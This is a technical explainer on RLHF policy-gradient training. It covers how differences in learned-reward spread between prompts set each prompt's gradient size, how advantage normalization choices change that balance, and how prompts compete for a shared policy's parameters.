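# How the spread of learned rewards divides a shared policy's learning among prompts

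## Training one model on many prompts with a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second network learns from those choices to score any answer, and the developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as one of several stages that now follow a model's initial training on text.

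A prompt is the text a user sends, and a response is the text the model returns. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy and write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

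The same parameters $\theta$ produce the replies to both a request for a birthday poem and a question about combining two medicines, so an update from one prompt can change the response to the other.

### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is the network that scores responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a typical way to build one. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The data covered about 33,000 prompts. The researchers then removed the final layer of a language model, which produces token probabilities, and trained what remained to output a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$.

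Nobody tells the network what the number should be. The training data hold only choices, so the developers need an assumption that connects choices to numbers, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

The log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their rewards. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of 1 point raises the chance to about 73% and a lead of 2 points to about 88%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to people's actual choices. This loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one, and large when the rejected one scores higher.

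The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to both does not change any predicted choice. The added constant, called an offset, can vary from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition and warns against treating the raw score as an absolute measure of value. For example, a reward of 5 for a poem and 2 for a medical answer does not show that the poem is the better response. OpenAI's researchers shifted all rewards so that the contractors' demonstration answers averaged zero, but a single shift for the whole reward model does not remove the differences in offset between prompts.

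Doubling all the rewards on a prompt, however, doubles the differences between them, so a predicted 73% chance that one response is preferred to another becomes 88%. Comparisons therefore do constrain how far apart the rewards on a prompt lie, although it is harder to say what a gap of a given size measures.

### The objective and its gradient

Once the reward model is ready, the developer holds it fixed and trains the policy. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, write the goal as an average of averages:

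$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The inner average is the expected reward on one prompt, taken over the policy's responses to it. The outer average runs over the training prompts. The formula omits the penalty that RLHF usually includes for drifting too far from the starting model.

Each prompt counts equally in the outer average, but the objective uses the reward model's scores without rescaling them for each prompt. If the available rewards run from −1 to 2 on one prompt and from 5.0 to 5.4 on another, the policy can gain at most 3 points on the first and 0.4 on the second. So improving on some prompts raises the objective more than improving on others, whichever algorithm optimizes it.

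To raise $J$, the developer needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises it fastest. Computing the inner average exactly would mean scoring every possible response. The way round this is the identity $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which turns the gradient into another average over the policy's own responses:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

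This is the policy gradient, and the training program can estimate it by sampling. The program draws a prompt, samples a response from the model, finds the change to the parameters that would make that response more probable, and multiplies the change by the reward. It then averages the results over many samples and moves the parameters a small step in the averaged direction.

### Why offsets cancel and scales do not

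Take one prompt $x$ and two constants, $c$ and $k$. Adding $c$ to every reward on that prompt, or multiplying every reward by $k$, has these effects on the prompt's expected gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[(r+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}_y\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] + c\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_y\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

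$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[k\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] = k\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

In the first line, the probabilities of all responses sum to 1 for any parameters, so the gradient of the sum is zero and $c$ disappears. In the second, $k$ factors out of the average. The expected gradient therefore does not depend on the offset, which cannot be determined from comparisons, but it is proportional to the scale of the rewards.

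The first line also lets developers subtract any number from the rewards on a prompt, as long as the number does not depend on the response. This number is called a baseline, and a good one makes the samples much less noisy. Suppose four responses to one prompt earn 5.4, 5.3, 5.1 and 5.0. With the raw rewards, each response, including the worst, contributes a push to make itself more probable, and the better responses gain probability only on average over many draws. Subtracting 5.2 gives +0.2, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, so the update pushes towards the first two responses and away from the last two.

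An advantage is a reward minus its baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, trains an extra network to predict the baseline. DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline.

Strictly, a group's mean reward breaks the rule about baselines, because it includes the reward of the response being assessed, but this does little harm. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) show that in a group of $G$ responses the advantage is exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the one obtained from the mean of the *other* responses, which obeys the rule. This factor is the same for every prompt (three quarters for groups of four), so a larger step size makes up for it.

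### Reward spread and three kinds of advantage

Subtracting a baseline leaves the scale $k$ untouched. The natural measure of that scale on a given prompt is the reward spread, the standard deviation of reward over the responses that the current policy gives:

$$s(x) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-m(x))^2\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the mean reward on the prompt. The square of the spread is the reward variance, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently drawn responses. Adding the same constant to every reward on the prompt doesn't change the spread, and multiplying the rewards by a positive $k$ multiplies the spread by $k$.

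The average weights each response by how likely the policy is to give it. A response that the policy almost never gives adds very little, however low its reward. The spread therefore depends on the prompt, the reward model and the current policy, and it can change during training. The training program estimates it from the sampled group of responses.

Suppose four responses to prompt A earn rewards of 2.00, 1.25, −0.25 and −1.00, with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of about 1.19. There are three common ways to turn these rewards into advantages.

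The simplest option is to only subtract 0.50, which gives the unnormalized advantage. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed this for GRPO and named the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". *CUA-Gym* (2026), a project that trains agents to operate computers, does the same because its rewards already lie on a fixed scale from 0 to 1.

Standard GRPO then divides by the group's own standard deviation, 1.19, a step called per-prompt normalization. Implementations often add a tiny constant to the divisor because the standard deviation is zero when all the rewards in a group are equal.

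Batch normalization also divides the advantages, but by one number for the whole batch, which is all the responses used in one round of training. To see the difference, we need a batch with two prompts, A and B, where B is the prompt above, with rewards of 5.4, 5.3, 5.1 and 5.0. The standard deviation of their eight unnormalized advantages is about 0.85.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 2.00, 1.25, −0.25, −1.00 | 5.40, 5.30, 5.10, 5.00 |
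| Unnormalized advantage | 1.50, 0.75, −0.75, −1.50 | 0.20, 0.10, −0.10, −0.20 |
| Per-prompt normalization | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
| Batch normalization | 1.77, 0.89, −0.89, −1.77 | 0.24, 0.12, −0.12, −0.24 |

Per-prompt normalization gives the two prompts identical advantages because B's rewards have the same pattern as A's on a smaller scale. In the other two rows, no normalization and batch normalization, A's advantages are 7.5 times B's. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, explains that batch normalization applies the same constants to every sample, whereas group (per-prompt) normalization applies a factor that varies by prompt. Batch normalization therefore doesn't change the balance between prompts.

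*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes that many programs compute the batch statistics separately for each minibatch, a small portion of the batch, and that these estimates can be noisy. Two prompts in different minibatches then get somewhat different divisors. The baseline can also vary. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one version that subtracts each group's mean before dividing by the batch's standard deviation, as in the table, and another that subtracts the mean of the whole batch. With A and B that mean would be 2.85, so all four of A's advantages would be negative and all four of B's positive. These offsets would still have little effect on the average direction of the update in a large batch, but they would add noise and inflate the common divisor.

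All three options are in use. Hugging Face's open-source *GRPO Trainer* has a setting that selects among them, and it divides by the group's standard deviation by default. According to its documentation, without any scaling the size of updates will "depend directly on the raw reward scale and batch composition." Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried all three in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* and chose batch normalization for their recommended recipe. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, describes a similar choice. Both projects trained on problems whose answers a program can check, but Hu and colleagues also used batch normalization with a learned reward. They trained a policy on 20,000 varied prompts with a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to about 700,000 human preference pairs. A prompt whose rewards had a large spread kept its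 full weight relative to the others.

The optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes, does not even out the prompts' contributions either. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the whole batch's gradient. Razin and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that a prompt with a small reward spread still contributes very little compared with the others in its batch.

If responses to prompt A differ by 3 points from best to worst and responses to prompt B by 0.4, A's gradient on the shared parameters is about seven times as large, other things equal. *Manifold Bandits* (2026), a paper on choosing which prompts to train on, observes that the gradient also depends on the term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which can differ between prompts with the same spread. The factor of seven comes only from the reward model's scores, so A may not deserve its larger share of the learning. The factor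 would be the same if A were the question about combining two medicines, where a bad answer could put someone in hospital, and B the birthday poem, or the reverse.

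## How a prompt's reward spread sets the size of its gradient

The size of a prompt's gradient is exactly the product of three numbers: the reward spread, the correlation between the rewards and the changes that the parameters can make, and the sensitivity of the policy's probabilities to those changes. If two prompts have the same correlation and sensitivity, the ratio of their gradient sizes equals the ratio of their reward spreads.

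### Three factors in one gradient

For a single prompt $x$, let $\phi(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. This vector has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the log-probability of response $y$ changes as that parameter increases. Statisticians call it the score function, but it is unrelated to the reward model's scores.

As with any baseline, subtracting the mean reward $m(x)$ leaves the prompt's gradient $g(x)$ unchanged:

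$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}_y\big[r(x,y)\,\phi(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_y\big[(r(x,y)-m(x))\,\phi(y)\big]=\mathrm{Cov}_y(r,\phi)$$

For each parameter, the gradient is the covariance between a response's reward and the rate at which the response's log-probability increases with that parameter. It is positive when raising the parameter tends to make responses with above-average reward more likely.

To find the length of this vector, let $u$ be the unit vector pointing along $g(x)$, and let $\phi_u(y)=u\cdot\phi(y)$ be the part of the score function in that direction, which is a single number for each response. The length of $g(x)$ is then the covariance between $r$ and $\phi_u$. Any covariance of two numbers equals the product of their standard deviations and their correlation, so

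$$\|g(x)\| = s(x)\cdot\rho(x)\cdot\tau(x)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the reward spread, $\rho(x)$ is the correlation between $r$ and $\phi_u$, and $\tau(x)$ is the standard deviation of $\phi_u$.

The correlation lies between 0 and 1. It is high when a single small change to the parameters can make the high-reward responses more likely and the low-reward ones less likely. For example, a policy might have one parameter, which shifts probability from short answers to long ones, and currently give short, medium and long answers a third of the time each. If the medium answer earns 1 and the others earn 0, the spread is 0.47, but the gradient is zero because a small move of the parameter in either direction barely changes the probability of the medium answer. A language model has billions of parameters and can separate responses in many more ways, but a change that makes one good response more likely can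 still make another less likely.

The sensitivity $\tau(x)$ measures how much the log-probabilities of the responses change as the parameters move along $u$. Its square is the Fisher information of the policy along $u$. $\tau(x)$ depends on the policy and, through $u$, on the pattern of the rewards but not their scale. Longer responses tend to raise it, because the score function of a response is the sum of the score functions of its tokens.

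Multiplying a prompt's rewards by a positive number changes only the first of the three factors, the spread.

A correlation cannot exceed 1, and the part of a vector along one direction cannot be longer than the vector. Together these facts give the Cauchy–Schwarz bound:

$$\|g(x)\|\le s(x)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_y\big[\|\phi(y)\|^2\big]}$$

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove this inequality and measure the relation in practice. They trained language-model agents on tasks such as planning puzzles and compared the gradients across six equal groups of prompts, ordered from low to high reward variance. The part of the gradient that comes from rewards was larger in each successive group. The part that comes from penalties unrelated to reward stayed flat, so it supplied most of the update on low-variance prompts. The rewards came from the environment, not from a model of human preferences,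 but the inequality holds for either.

### The two-thirds power in Razin and colleagues' theorem

Razin and colleagues proved an earlier bound in their 2023 paper. Their Theorem 1 assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1:

$$\|g(x)\|\le 6\,L\,\gamma(x)\,s(x)^{2/3}$$

$L$ is the length of the response in tokens. The factor $\gamma(x)$ caps how strongly a small parameter change can move the model's logits, the raw numbers it converts into token probabilities. The mean reward does not appear. If a policy's likely responses are all equally bad, its gradient is close to zero even though it could improve a great deal. This can happen even when the policy writes thousands of different responses, as long as the reward model rates them alike.

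The proof divides the responses into those whose reward lies within a distance $c$ of the mean and those farther away. The nearby responses can contribute at most $2L\gamma c$ to the gradient. Chebyshev's inequality limits the total probability of the distant ones to $s^2/c^2$, so they can contribute at most $4L\gamma s^2/c^2$. A smaller $c$ lowers the first limit but raises the second. Choosing $c=s^{2/3}$ makes both limits multiples of $s^{2/3}$, and their sum is the bound.

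The gradient scales in proportion to the rewards, but the theorem's bound scales as $s^{2/3}$. Halving every reward therefore halves the gradient but lowers the bound by only 37%. These are consistent because the theorem gives only an upper bound, and the gradient can lie far below it. The bound scales differently because the theorem keeps the permitted range of rewards fixed. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$ instead, dividing them by $R$, applying the theorem and multiplying the result by $R$ gives a bound of $6L\gamma R^{1/3}s^{2/3}$. Halving the rewards then halves both $R$ and $s$, which halves the bound.

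The gradient also has a lower ceiling that is linear in the spread. The same paper shows that the score function of one token has a length of at most $2\gamma$, so the score function of a whole response has a length of at most $2L\gamma$. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound then gives $\|g(x)\|\le 2L\gamma\,s(x)$. At a spread of 0.001, this ceiling is $0.002\,L\gamma$, while Theorem 1 gives $0.06\,L\gamma$. The power of two thirds in Theorem 1 therefore comes from the method of proof and does not describe how fast gradients shrink.

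PPO needs a separate result because it does not follow $g(x)$ exactly. It takes several steps on one batch of responses and compares each response's current probability with its probability when the batch began. Suppose the ratio between them has moved more than a set amount $\delta$ away from 1, in the direction that the advantage favours. PPO then clips the response's term in the objective, and the response stops contributing to the gradient. Proposition 1 of the 2023 paper covers this case:

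$$\|g_{\text{PPO}}(x)\|\le 6\,L\,\gamma(x)\Big(s(x)^{2/3}+\frac{2}{\delta}\,\mathrm{TV}(x)\Big)$$

$\mathrm{TV}(x)$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in the responses' probabilities since the batch began. At the first step, this distance is zero and PPO's gradient equals $g(x)$. After that, the upper bound loosens quickly. With $\delta=0.2$, a distance of 0.01 raises the bound by as much as a reward spread of about 0.03 would.

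The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model fits the same scheme. In their 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues extend the bound to the penalized objective by replacing the reward with

$$r(x,y)-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The three-factor formula also holds exactly with this replacement. When training begins, the policy and the starting model are identical, so the penalty is zero for every response and only the reward spread counts. Later on, a prompt whose responses all earn the same reward can still have a gradient, which pulls the policy back towards the starting model.

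### A prompt with two possible responses

The smallest example makes all three factors visible. Suppose that the policy has only two responses to a prompt. It gives the better one with probability $p$, and that response earns $D$ more than the other. One parameter, the logit $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, controls the probability. The expected reward $J_x$ is the lower reward plus $Dp$, and its gradient is

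$$\frac{dJ_x}{dz}=D\,p(1-p)$$

The spread is $D\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the sensitivity is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and the correlation is 1. Their product is the gradient.

| Probability of better response | Reward gap | Reward spread | Reward variance | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

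Doubling the reward gap at $p=0.5$ doubles the spread (the standard deviation) and the gradient but quadruples the variance. Lowering $p$ from 0.5 to 0.1 with a gap of 1 cuts both the gradient and the variance by 64%, but the spread by only 40%. So the gradient scales with the spread when the rewards change and with the variance when the probabilities change. Spread alone therefore doesn't determine the size of a gradient. Two prompts in the table have a spread of 0.5, but one has a gradient of 0.25 and the other has a gradient of 0.15.

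This explains why some papers relate the gradient to the variance. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy on questions with one right answer, which earns 1 while every other answer earns 0. It proves that a prompt's gradient is at most a constant times its reward variance. The reward gap is always 1 in this setting, so only the probability of success can vary. A learned reward model produces different gaps on different prompts, so neither the variance nor the standard deviation is enough to rank their gradients by size.

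The formula extends to prompts with many responses if each response either passes or fails. Let $p$ be the probability of passing and $D$ the extra reward for it. The gradient is then $D\,p(1-p)$ times the difference between the average score function of passing responses and that of failing ones. With only two responses and one logit, this difference is 1. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) isolates the difference as the part of GRPO's gradient that depends on reward. Dividing the gradient by the reward spread, $D\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, leaves a factor of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so some imbalance between prompts remains. For example, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) shows that, with rewards of +1 and −1, the absolute advantages in a GRPO group add up to the group's size times the standard deviation of its rewards.

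The two-response case also counts against a stronger claim in *MMR1* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), that reward variance sets a minimum size for the gradient, so prompts with more variance guarantee more progress per step. The proof assumes that the squared gradient is at least some fixed positive constant times the reward variance. With two responses, the ratio of squared gradient to variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.01$. It approaches zero as the policy becomes more certain, so no single constant works for every prompt. *MMR1* justifies the assumption on the grounds that the policy has positive Fisher information, but so does the policy choosing among short, medium and long answers, whose gradient is zero. Reward spread therefore limits how large the gradient can be but doesn't guarantee a minimum size.

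Supervised training of the same policy to imitate the better response would instead give a gradient of $1-p$ on the logit, which is largest when the policy almost never gives that response. Policy-gradient training has little effect in that situation unless the reward gap is very large.

### Why shared rescaling keeps the prompts' relative weights

Prompts A and B from the previous section had rewards with the same pattern, but A's were 7.5 times as far apart. Suppose they push the parameters in the same direction, with gradients of size 7.5 and 1. A's gradient share, its part of the combined update, is 7.5 out of 8.5, or 88%. Multiplying all rewards in training by 10 changes the gradients to 75 and 10, so A's share stays at 88%. Batch normalization and a higher learning rate also leave A's share unchanged. If the objective includes a drift penalty of fixed strength, larger rewards reduce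 the penalty's relative influence on every prompt.

Adam is less obvious, because its purpose is to adjust step sizes. For each parameter it keeps a running average of the gradient, $\hat m$, and of the squared gradient, $\hat v$, and it moves the parameter by the learning rate times $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$. *Adam* (2014), the paper that introduced the method, shows that multiplying every gradient by $c$ multiplies both $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ by $c$, so the step stays the same. (This ignores a tiny constant that implementations add to the divisor.)

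However, the training program combines the contributions of A and B into one batch gradient before passing it to Adam. For each parameter, Adam divides both contributions by the same $\sqrt{\hat v}$, so if A supplied 7.5 and B supplied 1, the ratio in the final step is still 7.5 to 1. Razin and colleagues used Adam in their 2023 experiments on GRUE, a set of text-generation tasks, and prompts with small spreads still improved less than others.

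Adam's divisor can differ between parameters, which allows an exception. *Unit Scaling* (2023), a paper on training with low-precision numbers, notes that Adam's steps stay the same if each parameter's gradient is multiplied by its own positive constant. If A affected one set of parameters and B a separate set, Adam would cancel A's larger scale, and both prompts would move their own parameters at the same speed. Prompts to one language model share most of its parameters, so this effect can probably reduce the imbalance but not remove it.

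Adam also cannot fully cancel a multiplier that keeps changing. Ge and colleagues point out that this applies to batch normalization, whose divisor differs from one iteration to the next. If prompt A is in a batch full of prompts with wide reward spreads, the divisor is larger than it would be in a batch of prompts with narrow spreads, so A influences training less.

PPO's clipping can change the prompts' weights because it acts on individual responses. A's larger gradient tends to move its probabilities faster, so its responses can reach PPO's limit after fewer steps and drop out of the update while B's continue to contribute. This can narrow the difference in how far the two prompts' probabilities move during one batch. This clipping has no effect on the first step, and a response that stays within the limit keeps its full advantage. Clipping the rewards themselves to a fixed range could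 reduce wide spreads directly. Many training programs also clip the length of the whole batch's gradient, but that multiplies every prompt's contribution by the same number, so their shares stay the same.

### Reward variance and noise in the gradient estimate

The reward variance on a prompt differs from the variance of its estimated gradient. Reward variance describes how much the responses differ in reward, and without it the rewards produce no gradient. The variance of the estimated gradient, or sampling variance, is usually a defect. It describes how far a gradient computed from $G$ sampled responses tends to fall from the true $g(x)$. Drawing four times as many responses cuts the sampling variance to a quarter but does not change the reward variance.

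In the two-response case, suppose the baseline is the exact mean reward. Each sample of the better response contributes $D(1-p)^2$ to the estimated gradient, and each sample of the worse one contributes $Dp^2$. At $p=0.5$ both contributions equal $D/4$, so a single sample gives the gradient exactly, even though the reward variance is at its maximum for that gap. At $p=0.1$ the contributions are $0.81D$ and $0.01D$, and an average over 16 samples has mean $0.09D$ and standard deviation $0.06D$. Both the mean and the standard deviation are proportional to the reward gap $D$, so a wider gap increases the gradient but leaves the relative error of its estimate unchanged.

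Rare successes make this worse. With $p=0.01$ and a reward gap of about 5, the spread is again 0.5. In about 85% of groups of 16, the policy gives only the worse response, so all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing. A group with one better response produces a gradient about six times as large as the average. Two prompts with the same spread can therefore affect training quite differently, since one may contribute steadily while the other contributes large gradients only occasionally.

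Rewards can also add noise if the same response earns a different amount each time, as it might in a game with random events. In this case, Wang and colleagues prove that the true gradient is at most $\sqrt{G}\,s(x)/\sigma(x)$ times the typical error of its estimate, where $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the random part of the reward. This limit is loose because $s(x)$ includes the random part, so the ratio $s(x)/\sigma(x)$ can't fall below 1. Their argument gives a stricter limit if $s(x)$ covers only the differences between the responses' average rewards, since the random part averages out of $g(x)$.

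A learned reward model normally gives the same response the same reward every time, so $\sigma(x)$ is zero and the limit does not apply. Its errors also don't average out over repeated samples. If it overrates one response by 2 points, that error widens or narrows the spread just as a real difference in quality would, and more samples only give a more precise estimate of the resulting gradient.

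## When a larger gradient changes what the shared policy learns

With a larger gradient, the policy can improve on a prompt sooner, give better responses to it when training stops after a fixed number of steps, or settle on different responses if training continues indefinitely. Which of these effects occur depends largely on how much the prompts share parameters.

### A separate parameter for each prompt

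Take the case with two possible responses again, where the gradient on the logit is $D\,p(1-p)$. Suppose the reward gap $D$ is 4 on the request for a birthday poem and 1 on the question about combining two medicines, and each prompt has its own logit. With a small learning rate, the logit follows $dz/dt = D\,p(1-p)$, where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. The time needed to move from $z_0$ to $z_1$ is

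$$T=\frac{1}{D}\int_{z_0}^{z_1}\frac{dz}{p(1-p)}=\frac{1}{D}\Big[2z+e^{z}-e^{-z}\Big]_{z_0}^{z_1}$$

As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, $z$ rises from 0 to about 2.2. The bracket then equals 13.3, so the rise takes $13.3/D$ units of time, which is 3.3 units for the poem and 13.3 for the medical question.

| Time | Probability of better response, medical question (gap 1) | Probability of better response, poem (gap 4) |
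|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3.3 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 13.3 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.989 | 0.997 |

The poem's probability is higher whenever training stops, but both probabilities approach 1 as training continues. The reward gap therefore affects how fast the policy learns and what it has learned after a limited amount of training, but not the final policy. With a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the final policy would depend on the gap too.

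Policy-gradient training can be very slow on an input with a small initial reward spread. In their 2023 paper, Razin and colleagues analyse a linear classifier whose inputs are orthogonal, so training on one input doesn't affect the others. The right label earns 1 and every other label earns −1. They prove that if the model initially gets an input wrong, policy-gradient training takes time at least proportional to $1/s^2$, where $s$ is the input's initial reward spread. Supervised training takes time that grows only with $\ln(1/s)$. In the two-response case with a gap of 1, raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 108 units of time with the policy gradient and 5.6 with supervised training.

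The square in $1/s^2$ comes from the probabilities. The theorem fixes the reward gap at 2, so the spread can be small only if the right label is improbable. If the probabilities stay the same and the gap shrinks instead, the formula above gives a time proportional to $1/s$. The 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues also states its main result in terms of time, namely that expected reward rises slowly when the initial policy has low reward variance.

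### One parameter for two conflicting prompts

Now suppose that one logit serves both prompts and sets the probability $p$ of a long answer. On the medical question the long answer earns 1 more than the short one, and on the poem the short answer earns 4 more. Adding the two unnormalized gradients gives

$$p(1-p)\,(1-4)=-3\,p(1-p)$$

The poem supplies 80% of the total gradient magnitude. The summed gradient is negative for every $p$, so $p$ falls towards zero and the policy learns to give short answers to both prompts. Longer training makes the answers to the medical question worse. Swapping the two gaps would reverse the outcome.

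Short answers are the correct solution to the stated objective, because the two expected rewards add up to a constant plus $4-3p$, which is highest at $p=0$. Having more prompts can make up for a smaller gap in reward. For example, five prompts like the medical question would outweigh one like the poem, by 5 to 4.

With per-prompt normalization, the gradients are $+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for the medical question and $-\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for the poem. They cancel for every $p$, so the policy stays where it started, apart from random drift from sampling. The choice of advantage therefore changes the final policy.

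Sharing can also speed up learning. If the long answer were better on both prompts, the combined gradient would be $5\,p(1-p)$, and the medical question would reach $p=0.9$ in 2.7 units of time instead of 13.3.

### Partly shared parameters

Language models lie between these extremes. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) points out that an update on one example inevitably affects others. But a model's output also depends on the prompt, so the model can learn to answer a poem request and a medical question differently.

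A small example in between comes from Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*. It has two situations with opposite correct actions and three parameters. In terms of the two prompts, the logit for a long answer to the medical question is $\theta_1+\theta_3$, and the logit for a short answer to the poem is $\theta_2-\theta_3$. Each prompt has a parameter of its own, but raising $\theta_3$ helps the medical question and hurts the poem. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the better response on the medical question and the poem, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the reward gaps, then

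$$\frac{dp_1}{dt}=p_1(1-p_1)\big[\,2D_1\,p_1(1-p_1)-D_2\,p_2(1-p_2)\,\big]$$

Schaul and colleagues set both gaps to 1. If the probabilities also start equal, the bracket is positive and both prompts improve. With gaps of 1 and 4, the bracket starts negative. In a numerical solution starting from $p=0.5$, the medical question's probability first falls to about 0.41, and it is still at 0.42 when the poem's reaches 0.9, after about 2 units. The medical question then recovers as the poem's gradient shrinks, reaching 0.9 after roughly 15 units, compared with 6.6 without the poem.

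The policy still ends up with the right response to both prompts. But if a developer stopped training after 2 units, the policy would answer the medical question worse than it did before training.

Unequal starting probabilities can cause the same problem even when the gaps are equal. Schaul and colleagues show that when both probabilities start near zero, more than half of the starting points lead one prompt to improve while the other stalls or gets worse. In about 20% of their simulated runs, learning almost stopped for a while before the neglected prompt began to improve. These plateaus arise because a prompt's gradient shrinks as its good response becomes less likely. Supervised training doesn't shrink the gradient this way, and the plateaus disappear even though the prompts still conflict.

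### Capacity and early stopping

The policy recovers on the medical question because that question has its own parameter. Without $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the example becomes the fully shared case, where the conflict is permanent. So weights on prompts should matter less for the final policy when a model has enough capacity to fit every prompt.

Research on supervised training supports this. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) gave training examples different weights. The weights affected the networks early in training, but the effect faded if the networks could separate the training data. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the effect.

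In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) use a small experiment to show how weighting examples affects the order in which a network learns them. They trained a network to recognize four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the others. With equal weights on all examples, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With larger weights on the rare digits, it improved evenly on all four by about step 70. They also prove that, in a simplified model with enough capacity, both weightings eventually lead to the same solution.

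Every training run has a limited budget, so users get the policy as it is when training stops. A neglected prompt could also fall further behind in reinforcement learning than in these classifiers, because its gradient can shrink while the policy learns mostly from other prompts.

Khatri and colleagues separate speed from final performance in large runs on mathematics problems. They fit an S-shaped curve to the pass rate, using one number for its ceiling and two for how quickly it approaches that ceiling. They found that three kinds of advantage performed similarly, and they list normalization among the choices that mainly affect efficiency rather than the ceiling. This fits the view that the weights matter mostly for speed. However, each answer either passed or failed, so the reward gap was the same on every problem. The average pass rate also doesn't show whether gains on some prompts offset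 losses on others.

### When new weights turn the shared update around

Changing the prompts' weights can do harm even if every prompt's own gradient keeps its direction. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, show this for pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. For a single prompt, the gradient of pass@$k$ is the gradient of the ordinary success rate times

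$$w(x)=k\,(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With $k=8$, a problem with a success rate of 0.1 gets a weight of 3.8, and one with a success rate of 0.9 gets a weight of less than one millionth.

Let $\bar g$ be the average of all the prompts' gradients, and let $a(x)=g(x)\cdot\bar g$ be one prompt's agreement with it. A small step along the weighted update changes the average success rate in proportion to $\mathbb{E}_x[w(x)\,a(x)]$. This equals $\|\bar g\|^2$ when the weights are equal, so it cannot be negative. Unequal weights can make it negative, which lowers the average success rate, but only if prompts with negative agreement carry enough weight. This holds for any positive weights, including those that come from reward gaps.

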